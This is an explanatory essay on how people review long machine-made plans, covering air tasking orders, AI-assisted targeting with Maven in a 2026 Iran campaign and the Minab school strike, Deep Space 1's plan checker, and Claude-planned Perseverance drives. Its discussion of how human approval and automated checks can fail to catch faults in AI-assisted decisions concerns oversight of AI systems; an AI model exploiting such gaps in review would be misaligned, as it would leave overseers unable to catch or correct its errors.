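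Tanker planning has many such links. Suppose a tanker can supply 100,000 pounds of fuel, and three groups of four fighters need 8,000 pounds per aircraft, or 96,000 pounds in total. If a late change adds one fighter, they need 104,000 pounds, and the planner has to find another tanker or cut something. The second tanker may already be committed to a different mission, which then has to move too.

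Until about 2017, planners at the American air operations centre in Qatar used a whiteboard with magnetic pieces, and spreadsheets, to match tankers with the aircraft they would refuel. A small team of programmers and airmen then built them a program called Jigsaw, and the effort grew into Kessel Run, the Air Force's software unit. Jigsaw did the arithmetic and let several people see the same tanker plan, but planners using the first version still did the matching themselves. Kessel Run later built tools for other parts of the air tasking cycle, including the master air attack plan.

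The older systems are still in use. The 2024 U.S. Air Force manual assigns enlisted specialists to operate TBMCS, coordinate its reboots and troubleshoot imports of targets and airspace. Automation has reduced the typing, but the specialists still help make sure that data pass correctly from the attack-planning program to the one the Marines use. Staff must also keep backup procedures ready in case the automated systems fail.

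### Eighteen seconds per flight

One officer reviewing an order with 2,000 flights in ten hours would have 18 seconds for each flight. In that time the officer might check that the target number matches the list, but could hardly examine the imagery, the weapon, the route and the tanker.

Air staffs therefore divide the review by specialty. U.S. Air Force doctrine gives the planning division four core teams, which handle targeting, the master air attack plan, order production, and command and control. Within these teams, airspace managers look for conflicting routes, communications planners assign frequencies, and subject experts validate their parts of the special instructions. Each group checks the details in its specialty across many flights, so nobody has to read every flight in full.

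Reviewers also concentrate on exceptions, such as missions the software has highlighted or that have changed since the last version. For the rest, they trust earlier approvals. A planner who assigns an aircraft to a target on the approved list does not normally recheck whether the target is military. This is reasonable if the earlier check was sound and its evidence is still current. But when later reviewers rely on the same approval, the evidence may have been examined only once, even if three people have signed.

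Some faults can pass every specialist's check. Suppose an aircraft is carrying bombs with delayed fuses, chosen for a bunker, and the centre diverts it to a column of trucks. The trucks are a valid target, the aircraft is available and the route is clear, but the bombs will bury themselves in the ground before exploding. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn staff to check weapons and fuses when redirecting a flight.

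Inconsistent data can cause similar trouble. The U.S. Air Force targeting doctrine warns that if components invent their own identifiers for new targets, the wrong targets may be attacked. Maps may also use different datums, the reference systems that tie coordinates to the ground. An intelligence analyst can read a position correctly from a local map and a weapons planner can copy it correctly, but if neither converts the datum, the bomb may land hundreds of metres away. Some targeting systems could not exchange data with the main database, and in some theatres staff had to work around incompatible versions of it. The doctrine advises that everyone should ideally work from the same data.

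### Machine-assisted strikes in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 the US military was using Palantir's Maven Smart System to bring much of this information together, and NATO bought a version that spring. Meanwhile, the Air Force's DASH experiments tested software that proposed ways to carry out strikes. Maven's largest known use was in Operation Epic Fury, the US air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026.

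*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) summarises an account of Maven by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Maven combined satellite and drone imagery, radar signals and intercepted communications into one picture. It identified the unit best placed to strike a target and proposed an approach and munitions. Stanley said it replaced eight or nine systems and let commanders go from identifying a target to acting on it in a single program.

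In the traditional cycle, the target list and the attack plan are approved separately, with hours of work in between. A program that handles both can prevent copying errors and database mismatches, but it also removes a pause in which someone else might look at the target, unless the staff's procedures preserve it.

Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) cites a Washington Post figure of 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours of the attack. The White House counted more than 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said in a video reported by DefenseScoop that AI tools could turn processes that had taken hours or even days into seconds. He added that humans would always decide what to shoot and when.

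Cooper's "seconds" refer to data processing, and no official appears to have said how long a person spent on each approval. Review time also can't be calculated by dividing 24 hours by 1,000 targets, which gives 86 seconds per target, because many people can review targets in parallel and the military had chosen many of the targets long before the war. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former officials as saying that reviewers would look over such targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike.

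Accounts of the AI's contribution also differ. Maven's users could use Claude, Anthropic's language model, until the Pentagon barred the company in a dispute over autonomous weapons and surveillance. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets in Maven on the first day. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest. Both accounts may describe the same work, because a ranked point of interest can become a target as soon as an officer accepts it.

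### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the campaign, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations mission later reported 157 deaths, and other accounts say most of the dead were children. The evidence that the missile was American is strong. Just Security cites footage of a Tomahawk cruise missile striking the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard naval base on the same day, and missile fragments consistent with a Tomahawk. The United States is the only country in the war known to operate Tomahawks. An Associated Press investigation carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) in July also treats US responsibility as fact, but notes that the administration had not directly accepted blame.

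The building had once been part of the base, but satellite images analysed by the Washington Post, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), show separate entrances by early 2016 and a play area by 2017. Air Force Times notes that the school also had its own website. A reviewer who searched for the site by name or compared old and new images would have had a good chance of finding the mistake.

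The reasons the reviewers missed it are less certain, because the Pentagon had not published its inquiry as of late October. The explanations below come from unnamed officials and news reports.

According to a preliminary finding in March, the strike resulted from target coordinates based on outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Albergotti's sources said that people had built the target list over many years and that military lawyers could scrutinize it. The sources believed that the final reviewers had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared current images with older ones. Reviewers who noticed an anomaly could request a detailed comparison by computer vision software, but it is unclear whether anyone did. On this account, the final review before the strike relied on the same mistaken classification as the target list.

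The workload may have made this more likely. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI*, citing the Washington Post, reports that officials added hundreds of locations to potential target lists in the weeks before the war, though it was unclear whether the school was among them. A former Pentagon official told Hürriyet Daily News that staff cuts contributed to the error.

A more serious allegation emerged in July, when three sources told CNN that senior commanders had bypassed repeated warnings in the Pentagon's target-development software to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). In the CNN report carried by KEYT, two sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", to supply targets quickly at the start of the war. If the sources are right, the software did highlight an exception,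 but the people with authority to act on it bypassed it to save time.

Reports of the Pentagon's findings in September added that an intelligence analyst had noticed the changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of the American reports, says that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir's spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence.

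This account is compatible with CNN's. A general warning that a file was old could have reached commanders even though the specific note about the school did not. The expectation about Maven would also explain how a careful person could skip a check, assuming the program had already done it.

Officials disagree about whether AI selected the school. In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a person made the final decision, but he was not describing a record of it. Even if he is right, it matters what that person saw, including whether the screen showed the date of the intelligence.

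### What the approvals amounted to

Commanders describe human approval as a real decision. A Central Command spokesman quoted by Jewish World Review said that the tools do not make targeting decisions and that commanders select targets through a rigorous legal process. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* reports that military leaders similarly distinguish between AI that supports a strike and AI that controls one.

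Critics accept that a person approves each strike but doubt that the person checks enough. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British research institute, warned that approval "could end up just being a mere formality" if people rely on what the machine tells them. In September, witnesses at a congressional hearing said that human approval might not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

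The Minab case supports the critics' concern about shallow review more clearly than their concern about AI. Somebody apparently approved a target whose civilian use was visible in public sources, which could also have happened with a list made entirely by hand. The number of approved targets doesn't show how many bad ones reviewers removed. Without that figure and some measure of how many they missed, nobody outside the military can tell how well the reviews worked overall.

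There is little evidence from earlier campaigns. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early use of Maven in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm. Reported harm rose after Maven was introduced, but the rise alone does not show that Maven caused it, because the pace and type of strikes can also affect the level of harm.

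The legal standard is the same whether a person or a machine proposed the target. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence at Minab showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the laws of war require of an attacker. What was feasible depends partly on how much time the staff had. The building had stood on the same spot for years and the United States chose the day of its attack, so the staff had time to look at a recent photograph.

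## How the work of review grows with plan size

The figure of 18 seconds per flight applies only if a reviewer can judge each flight separately. Reviewers often cannot, because flights share tankers and depend on one another's timing. To rule out every conflict between flights, a reviewer would have to compare them with one another, and the number of comparisons grows much faster than the number of flights.

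A plan with *n* activities has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of activities. A plan with 100 activities has 4,950 pairs, which would take about 83 minutes to read at one second per pair. A plan with 1,000 has 499,500 pairs, which would take about 139 hours. Even the pairs in Sojourner's plan for sol 18, which had 197 activities, would take more than five hours to read, and its team had twelve hours or less for the whole day's work.

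Some faults appear only when three conditions coincide. *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* (Smith, Feather and Muscettola, 2000) describes one in the planner for Deep Space 1, an experimental spacecraft that NASA launched in 1998. The fault depended on how long the ion engine took to start, how soon the next navigation pictures were due, and how long the spacecraft took to turn towards the first asteroid. The team's tests covered every pair of the selected input values but missed the fault, which the team later found by luck during other work. A plan of 1,000 activities contains about 166 million groups of three, and a reviewer would need more than five years to read them at one second each.

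### Finding the pairs that matter

Reviewers do not check every pair of activities, because most pairs cannot affect each other. The two activities use different equipment, happen hours apart, and do not depend on each other's results. If each of 1,000 activities can interact with only ten others, 5,000 pairs remain, which a reviewer could read in about 83 minutes at one second per pair.

It is hard to know which pairs of activities in a large plan need to be checked against each other. On a timeline, a reviewer can easily spot an arm movement that overlaps a drive. It is much harder to spot that a long afternoon observation will leave too little charge for a heater before dawn, because dozens of harmless activities lie between the two. The heater may also be only the last of many small demands on the battery, so that no single pair is at fault. *AstroAgentBench* (2026), a set of space planning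 problems for testing AI agents, therefore uses a checking program that reconstructs each plan over the whole mission period. The program tests timing, geometry and resources together, since a plan can be invalid even if every action in it looks acceptable.

### How many faults get through

Longer plans are more likely to contain a fault and more likely to contain one that reviewers miss. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each activity has a 0.1% chance of containing a fault and reviewers catch 90% of faults, each independently of the others. A plan with *n* activities then has a 1 − 0.999^*n* chance of containing at least one fault, and a 1 − 0.9999^*n* chance of containing at least one that reviewers miss.

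| Activities | Hours to read every pair | Plans with at least one fault | Plans with a fault after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.4 | 10% | 1% |
| 500 | 35 | 39% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 139 | 63% | 10% |
| 2,000 | 555 | 86% | 18% |

If reviewers catch 90% of faults, about one in ten plans with 1,000 activities still flies with a fault. To make such a plan as safe as one with 100 activities, they would have to catch 99% of faults while reading ten times as much. They are more likely to catch less than 90%, because they have less time for each activity and they get tired. If they caught only 70%, about 26% of the plans would fly with a fault.

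Assuming independence also makes review look more effective than it is, especially when there is a second reviewer. If two people each catch 90% of faults and their misses are unrelated, only 1% get past both. But suppose neither can recognise 5% of faults, perhaps because both are using the same outdated map. Each reviewer could still catch 90% overall, but 5.3% of faults would get past both, and adding more reviewers with the same map could not bring the figure below 5%. Officials' accounts suggest that the final reviewers of the Minab target had this problem.

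Faults can also share a cause. If somebody enters the wrong warm-up time for an instrument, every observation with that instrument may start too early. A reviewer who accepts the first of these observations will probably accept the rest, so an approved plan may contain dozens of faults.

### Ways of reading less

Grouping activities into a hierarchy saves the most reading. If a team arranges 1,000 activities in 50 blocks of 20, a reviewer can compare the activities within each block and then compare the blocks. That takes 10,725 comparisons, or about three hours instead of 139. The method works only if each block's description includes everything that could affect another block. If a block called "photograph asteroid" also heats the camera, but its description omits the heat, a reviewer comparing blocks will not notice the conflict with the next block, which needs a cold camera.

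A team can also review only what has changed, as the Mars Express operators did when a command file arrived late. If ten activities out of 1,000 change, 9,945 pairs involve at least one of them, which still take nearly three hours to read. The earlier approval of the other pairs must also still hold. The Deep Space 1 team faced this problem with its software. Every repair altered a system the team had already tested, and its method did not show which tests a repair affected. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues report in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (1999) that a review board rejected 18 of 66 requested changes, including six of the last ten. The board often preferred to fly with a known bug and choose goals that would avoid it.

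An exception list shows only the items that a program has flagged, so a list of twelve warnings takes the same time to read however long the plan is. Wilkins, Lee and Berry (2003), who worked on software for monitoring plans as teams carry them out, argue that people need this kind of help once a plan coordinates several hundred team members. But the program flags an item only if somebody has written a rule for it, so an empty list may mean that the plan is good or that a rule is missing.

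Summary measures reduce a plan, or the planner's work on it, to a few numbers or a curve. The *Deep Space 1 Technology Validation Report* describes a graph of the planner's progress against the number of steps it had taken. During the flight, the curve differed from the one in a ground test, and the engineers traced this to a difference between the asteroid target files on the spacecraft and on the ground. They could use the graph to detect a difference, but not to judge whether the plan was wrong, and in this case the plan was correct.

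Simulation can show cumulative effects that checking activities in pairs would miss, such as the charge left in a battery at dawn. However, each run follows one assumed course of events, and realistic simulators can be slow. One of Deep Space 1's best test facilities ran no faster than real time, and the team completed only ten tests on it in four weeks. A cruder simulation covered six days of operations in less than an hour.

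### The Deep Space 1 plan checker

Deep Space 1 was due to fly for several days under the control of Remote Agent, a group of programs that included an onboard planner. Nobody would approve its plans before the spacecraft carried them out, so the engineers had to judge the planner in advance from the plans it made in tests. There were thousands of test cases and hundreds of rules, and NASA Tech Briefs (2001) calls checking such plans by hand "infeasibly time-consuming".

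Feather and Smith, in *Automatic Generation of Test Oracles*, explain how they automated the work. Martin Feather was a specialist in testing software and knew little about planners. In 1997 he tried using a database to check simple design documents, and then translated a few of the planner's constraints into database queries by hand. The planner had more than 200 constraints on timing, and its developers expected to keep changing them, so the next step was a program that translated them automatically. The finished checker worked in three steps:

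1. Load all the activities in a plan into the database.
2. Translate each of the planner's constraints into a query.
3. Run the queries and report how the plan satisfied or broke each constraint.

One constraint required every idle period of the ion engine to lead directly into a period of thrust. In logical notation, the query was roughly

∀*x* [Idle(*x*) → ∃*y* (Thrust(*y*) ∧ end(*x*) = start(*y*))]

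A thrust period must start exactly when each idle period ends. A planner has to search a vast number of possible plans for one that satisfies all such conditions, while the checker only had to check one finished plan, which is much easier. It took about two minutes for a typical plan and could work through a whole series unattended. When the constraints changed, the engineers ran the translator again.

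The planner's developers wanted its report to give more detail than pass or fail. A plan with no idle periods satisfies the constraint above without testing it, so the report separated these empty passes from real ones. For a real pass, it identified the thrust period that satisfied the constraint. It also listed any conditions that the next plan would have to meet, because a constraint could apply beyond the end of the current plan.

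Each plan came with a rationale, the planner's own record of the constraints behind each activity. The checker compared this record with the constraints it had found relevant. A mismatch could mean that the planner had reached a valid plan for the wrong reasons, or that the checker had missed something.

Ben Smith, a planning specialist, added another test. The planner accepted only certain forms of constraint, so its developers sometimes had to break a simple requirement into several pieces. The database language was more flexible, and Smith could often write the original requirement as a single query. If the developers had split the requirement incorrectly, a plan could satisfy all the pieces and still fail Smith's query.

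While Feather was building the checker, most of its alarms were false. He started with a plan that experts had already approved, so any fault it reported there was probably his own mistake. When it reported many faults in other plans, he assumed he had misunderstood the planner's language, which was a good working assumption because real faults were rare. He also planted errors in genuine plans to see whether the checker would catch them. Few of the human reviews described so far seem to have been tested this way.

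Smith and colleagues count 51 bugs that affected the correctness of plans over the whole test campaign. The systematic tests, whose plans went through the checker, exposed 42 of them. There is no separate count of bugs that the checker found and people would have missed, but the total shows that the planner sometimes broke its requirements, even if any one plan was unlikely to be faulty.

Automation still left engineers with weeks of work. A round of 289 test cases took nearly six working weeks, or more than 45 minutes of work per case at 40 hours a week. Running the tests and the checker took only a tenth of a week. Engineers spent three weeks updating and debugging the tests, mostly because the planner's inputs and model kept changing, and another week and a half studying the results. Incorrect plans were easier to diagnose than failures to find a plan, because the checker identified the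 activities at fault.

### Checkers that share the planner's gaps

Software that can check a long plan in two minutes makes the 499,500 pairs largely unimportant for rules in the planner's model, which is a great advantage over reading. But most of the Deep Space 1 queries were translations of the planner's own constraints, so they could show that the planner had violated its model, but not that the model was wrong.

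Suppose the engineers had forgotten a rule against pointing the camera near the Sun. The planner might point it there, and the checker would pass the plan because the translator would have had no such rule to translate. The checker was independent of the planner in its code and method, but its information about the spacecraft came from the same source.

Smith and colleagues saw "little point in validating the model against itself", so they wrote a small, separate set of requirements in formal logic and asked spacecraft experts to review an English version. This gave reviewers a short list to read, and its length does not depend on how many plans the planner makes or how long they are. The team acknowledged that the list might be incomplete, or that the English might not match the logic. Chien (2022), in *Formal Methods for Trusted Space Autonomy*, notes more generally that a specification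 written for checking is itself suspect and may need checking too.

Even a separate list does not help if the tests never produce the situation that matters. According to Nayak and colleagues, the testers assumed the spacecraft would take at most 20 minutes to turn, but some turns could take more than an hour. The longer turns strained the planner in ways the tests had not covered. This was one of several reasons engineers kept finding problems outside the formal tests in 1999, which led them to submit 22 change requests. In most of these cases the planner ran out of time before it found a plan, so the checker had no plan to examine.

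Later systems vary in how far they separate the checks from the planner. For Earth Observing-1, a NASA satellite with an onboard planner, Chien reports that engineers generated some of the checks from the planner's own descriptions of activities and resources. Other layers of software and hardware could also enforce the flight rules, and a safety review examined more than 80 ways incorrect operations might harm the spacecraft.

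*Ground-Side Mission Plan Compilation with Policy-as-Code Guardrails for Cloud-Native Satellite Platforms* (2026) describes a program that turns satellite plans into computing jobs. The program first checks a plan's form, then applies a separate set of rules. The second check caught three types of error that the first missed. The developers could have combined the two, but they kept the second set of rules separate so that a reviewer could run and audit it without the rest of the program. This makes it easier for an outsider to notice a missing rule, but someone still has to review the rules.

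Passing a check can also become weaker evidence that a plan is sound when the planner has used the same checker to correct the plan. In *IFPV* (2026), a system for planning military operations, a language model drafts a plan and a rule-based program checks it. The program sends any violations back to the model, which repairs the plan and resubmits it. This removes many faults before a person sees the plan, but those that remain will mostly be ones the rules cannot detect, so passing the final check is little evidence that the plan is free of them.

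In the earlier illustration, suppose a fifth of the faults come from conditions missing from the model, and a checker catches all the others. About 18% of plans with 1,000 activities would still contain a fault, and running the checker again would change nothing. If reviewers caught 90% of the remaining faults, the figure would fall to 2%. They would do best to examine what the model leaves out, such as whether the forecast behind the plan is still current, instead of repeating the checker's comparisons.

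Reading the list of rules may not reveal all the gaps because, as Kirkpatrick, Dilkina and Havens noted, people may overlook a condition until a plan violates it. *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (2023), which describes using language models to write planning models, therefore has people review both the planning model and the plans it produces.

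## Constraints missing from the planner's model

Planners are brittle because their models leave out conditions that matter, known as unmodeled constraints, and reviewers can't tell from the finished plan what is missing. A planner whose model leaves out soft sand returns a complete route across it that looks as sound as a route over bedrock. This is harder to notice than the failure on Deep Space 1, when the planner ran out of time and the engineers could see that they had no plan.

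Suppose a planner's model allows a rover to climb any slope under 20 degrees but does not account for wheel slip. A plan to drive 30 metres up a 15-degree slope passes the slope check even if the soil is too loose for the rover to cover that distance. With 50% slip, the rover would cover only 15 metres, and with 94% slip, less than two.

Review can make up for the gap only if somebody knows the missing condition and applies it to the plan.

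| Who had the missing knowledge | What happens | Main example |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer, who used it | The reviewer corrects the plan before the machine carries it out | Perseverance, 2025 |
| The team, but nobody applied it | The fault passes review and appears in operation | Mars Global Surveyor, 2006 |
| Nobody | The fault passes review and appears in operation | Spirit, 2009 |

When the planner's model lacks a constraint, a plan can satisfy every rule in the model and still be faulty. Only a reviewer who knows about the constraint and applies that knowledge can stop the fault before execution. Reviewers who don't know about it approve the plan. Sometimes they can gather the missing information, as Opportunity's team did when it stopped the rover in front of a rock and photographed it.

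Reviewers often have knowledge that the planner's model lacks. TAPs knew of preferences that MAPGEN could not represent, and Mars Express operators knew about the camera's second data store. Rover driving provides a more recent example.

### Perseverance's AI-planned drives

For 28 years, human drivers planned the routes of NASA's Mars rovers by marking waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance instead drove to waypoints generated by Claude, Anthropic's AI model. According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), Claude worked from high-resolution images taken by a Mars orbiter and slope data from digital elevation models. It identified bedrock, outcrops, boulder fields and sand ripples, then produced a continuous path with waypoints.

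Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes the method in more detail. JPL's engineers first gave Claude data and lessons from their years of driving the rover. Claude joined ten-metre segments into a path, then criticised and revised its own waypoints. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, which engineers had developed for the Mars Exploration Rovers.

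The engineers ran the commands through the simulation they use every day, a virtual copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables. JPL says this ensured that the commands were compatible with the rover's flight software. According to Anthropic, the simulation also checked the rover's projected positions and predicted hazards along the route. The number of variables reflects how detailed the simulation was but doesn't measure how well it represented the terrain.

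The drivers then corrected the route using ground-level pictures that Claude had not seen. The pictures gave a clearer view of sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor, and the drivers split the route there more precisely than Claude had. Anthropic says that only minor changes were needed and describes only this one.

JPL, by contrast, says the AI used the same imagery and data that human planners rely on. JPL may have meant the orbital data that people use to lay out a long route, but drivers also use pictures from the rover. NASA's *Mapping Perseverance’s Route With AI* shows that on 10 December the drivers planned the first stretch themselves from the rover's images of the surface ahead. Anthropic's more specific account is therefore easier to believe, and JPL's statement that the AI created the route without human route planners' input is too strong.

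Perseverance drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 metres on the second. Both drives succeeded, but two successes are weak evidence of reliability. A method that failed one time in five would still complete two drives in a row 64% of the time. Nobody tested the uncorrected route, so it is unknown whether the drivers' change prevented trouble. The rover's navigation software also provided some protection, because it steers around obstacles between waypoints and must keep the rover inside zones the map marks as permitted.

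The engineers estimate that using Claude this way will halve the time needed to plan a route, though Anthropic doesn't say how many hours that would save. Vandi Verma, a roboticist on the rover team, hopes such tools will help rovers make kilometre-long drives with less work for operators. At ten metres a segment, a kilometre-long drive would have about 100 segments, while the longer December drive had about 25. A driver could still check each segment on an orbital map, but the rover's cameras may not show the far end of the route clearly, or at all. For that part, the driver would have much the same information as Claude and could not make the kind of correction the drivers made in December.

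Nobody seems to have published a technical paper on the drives. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reviews the rover's operations up to that month without mentioning them. Nobody seems to have announced another AI-planned drive either. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (October 2026) still described the waypoints as selected by rover planners on Earth. Giving Claude the ground-level pictures would be an obvious improvement, but neither organisation says whether the engineers have done so.

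A language model can also help people question a planner's route. *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty* (Ho, Adang and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that explains a conventional planner's routes for a simulated Moon rover. A scientist can ask it to add a stop or change the start time, and it reruns the planner and reports the result. A second language model judged 90.9% of its responses faithful to the planner's output, compared with 26.7% for the same model without the planning tools or mission documents. When the two models swapped roles, the assistant's score was 65.3%.

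An explanation can accurately reflect the planner's reasoning and still leave out conditions that are missing from the planner's model. The assistant also lacked a constraint that the developers had built into the planner. The rover has to zigzag when it drives directly towards or away from the low Sun, because of the way its cameras point, and the documents the assistant consulted did not cover this.

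### The loss of Mars Global Surveyor

NASA lost contact with Mars Global Surveyor in November 2006, after the spacecraft had studied Mars for about nine years. People, not a planner, wrote the commands that led to the loss, so the case shows the limits of review but doesn't show how well planners work.

The spacecraft had two redundant control systems that were supposed to hold identical settings. The trouble began in September 2005, when the team updated the direction the main antenna would point in an emergency. It updated the two systems at different times and entered the direction with slightly different precision. The difference had no practical effect, but the team saw it in a later readout of the spacecraft's memory and decided to correct it.

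NASA's *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007), a preliminary report by an internal review board, traces what happened next:

1. In June 2006 the team sent the correction to the wrong memory addresses. This disabled the limits on the solar panels' movement and corrupted the antenna's emergency direction.
2. On 2 November a command to turn the panels away from the Sun drove one of them against its mechanical stop.
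3. The spacecraft's fault protection wrongly concluded that the panel was stuck and put the spacecraft into an emergency orientation, which exposed a battery to the Sun.
4. The battery overheated. The power software mistook this for overcharging and stopped charging it.
5. The other battery could not carry the full load, and both ran down, probably within 12 hours. The antenna was pointing away from Earth, so controllers could not see the problem or correct it.

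The team must have had the right addresses, because it had updated the same antenna setting on both systems nine months earlier. Checking the new command against the earlier ones could have exposed the mistake, and so could another memory readout in the five months before November. The board found that the team had followed its procedures, but that the procedures were inadequate to catch the errors. It said there should have been periodic reviews to confirm that the spacecraft's settings were still appropriate.

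JPL knew that command errors were a problem on Mars Global Surveyor before the spacecraft was lost. According to NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2005), errors on it and three other missions had prompted a comprehensive review of how JPL sent commands, which led to nine recommendations. After the loss, the board made ten more, which NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2007) passed on to other missions.

The mission had just begun its fourth extension, and NASA had reduced the mission's budget and staff over the years. The board found no direct evidence that these cuts caused the loss but judged that they can increase risk. It also criticised the mission for not assessing the risks of normal staff turnover. If only one person knows a constraint, the team loses that knowledge when the person leaves. Maimone and colleagues report that Perseverance's robotic operations team lost 25 people between September 2024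 and December 2025 and that, because of budget cuts, the project replaced only 40% of them.

### Errors in command files

JPL has tried to measure how often this sort of mistake happens by counting command file errors, since one lost spacecraft can't establish a rate. *Managing the Risk of Command File Errors* (Meshkat and Bryant, 2013) gives JPL's definition, which covers a mistake in a file sent to the spacecraft, a mistake in preparing or delivering it, and the failure to send a necessary file. An error counts even if it did no harm, so the figures include many harmless faults that passed review.

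Human error was also prominent in JPL's older records. *Analyzing human errors in flight mission operations* examined 1,580 reports of unexpected events from the Voyager and Magellan missions between 1977 and 1991, and classified 38% of the errors as human.

In *The Art & Science of Managing Command File Errors*, JPL engineer Leila Meshkat and her colleagues try to predict these errors by comparing the number in each month of a mission with what the team was doing. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose and fell in perfect proportion.

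| Monthly measure | Correlation with errors |
|---|---|
| Number of files sent | 0.57 |
| Novelty of the operations | 0.53 |
| Number of individual commands | 0.31 |
| Number of command blocks | 0.30 |
| Flight team's activity level | 0.22 |

Novelty was high in the first few months of a mission and during unusual operations, such as hitting a comet. Months with novel operations also tended to have more files, so the effects of novelty and the number of files are hard to separate. Together, these two measures explained about 40% of the variation in errors, and adding the other measures raised this to about 50%. The rest may be due to chance or something the team did not measure.

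Meshkat's prediction tool assigns each file a chance of containing an error, and raises that chance by half in a month with high novelty. Suppose a team sends 40 files in a month and each normally has a 1% chance of an error. The chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99^40, or about 33%. In a high-novelty month, the chance per file rises to 1.5%, and the chance of at least one error rises to about 45%.

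Managers can use such a forecast to judge whether their error count is unusual. Meshkat warned one team that its recent lack of errors might not be due to skill alone, because it was sending few commands and repeating similar ones. Likewise, a long run without faults during routine work does not show that a team reviewing machine-made plans would catch one during a new activity, when the planner's model is also more likely to have gaps.

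NASA's *Europa Clipper Uses New Software Assurance Process* (2015) reports that most of the errors resulted from human mistakes combined with problems in hardware, software or procedures. Several missions already in flight, including Curiosity's, used Meshkat's findings. Engineers on Europa Clipper, NASA's then-upcoming mission to one of Jupiter's moons, applied them while still designing the mission, when changes are easier to make.

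### Spirit and soft ground

In spring 2009 Spirit was driving backwards, dragging a front wheel that had failed three years earlier, when its wheels broke through a thin crust into loose sand. Engineers at JPL spent months testing escape maneuvers with rovers in a sandbox, but they could move Spirit only slightly. In January 2010 NASA declared it a stationary research station. It could no longer tilt its solar panels towards the low winter Sun, and it stopped communicating that March.

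Human drivers had chosen the route, so this was not a planner's mistake either. They knew that soft ground could trap a rover, because Opportunity had spent about five weeks stuck in a sand ripple in 2005. They did not know that firm-looking ground at this site hid loose sand, and a second reviewer could not have discovered it from the same pictures.

Perseverance's team has since had a similar surprise. In autumn 2024 it planned a route up a hill called Summerland Trail, where the slope was moderate and the ground looked like soil that Perseverance and Curiosity had crossed before. Maimone and colleagues report that the ground was far looser than expected, and that drive after drive stopped early because the wheels were slipping too much. The drivers noticed rocks showing through on the north side of the hill and guessed that the ground there would be firmer. They reached it by driving across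 the slope, sometimes backwards, and got the rover to the top.

The team did not know about the loose soil when it approved the first drives, but it had told the rover to stop if it slipped too far. The rover measures its slip by comparing pictures as it moves, and has done so for more than 99% of its driving. With such a limit, if the rover reaches soft sand that nobody knew about, the team loses a day's drive instead of the rover.

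The limit is useful only while the rover can measure its movement. Later that year, Perseverance crossed ground so featureless that it often could not take this measurement, and two drives stopped. For the next drive, the drivers switched off the normal protection and required a successful measurement only once every 20 metres. They chose that distance because the rover is designed so that it can free itself after 20 metres of driving without progress. The ground there had also proved firm.

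### Updating the model and the rules

After each of these surprises, Perseverance's team changed settings to reflect what it had learned. On Summerland Trail, the team began using tables that let the rover navigate by itself even where it slipped by more than 50%. The team also found that some rules were too strict. The rover's navigation software originally ruled out slopes above 16 degrees, a limit based on how a test version of Curiosity performed in pure sand. The limit caused little trouble on the crater floor, but for two months in 2024 steeper and rockier ground prevented the rover from navigating by itself at all.

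A group of engineers began revising the limits in April 2024, using simulations to check that changes such as a higher maximum slope would not harm overall performance. Some improvements required new software, which the rover did not start using until August 2025. Even then, the team had to leave some new features switched off. It could not finish testing them because engineers had taken motors from the test rover on Earth for another experiment.

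A correction can also introduce a new gap. The team changed some motor settings to prevent harsh braking, but after Summerland Trail the steering motors began reporting faults on easy ground. The faults were a side effect of the change, so the team had to adjust the settings again.

DARPA's Orbital Express mission needed a much faster way to update its planner. In 2007 its two satellites tested docking, refuelling and the replacement of parts in orbit. Much of this was new, so the staff learned some of the facts they needed for planning only during the mission. They wrote each lesson into the operating procedures, and a program translated the procedures into a model for ASPEN, the planner that JPL had earlier tested on Sojourner's plans. The staff could then include the new constraint in the next plan without waiting for a specialist to rewrite the model by hand. The program could not supply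 a condition that was missing from the procedures, so somebody still had to notice each problem in flight and write it down.

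## Experiments on people who review machine-made plans

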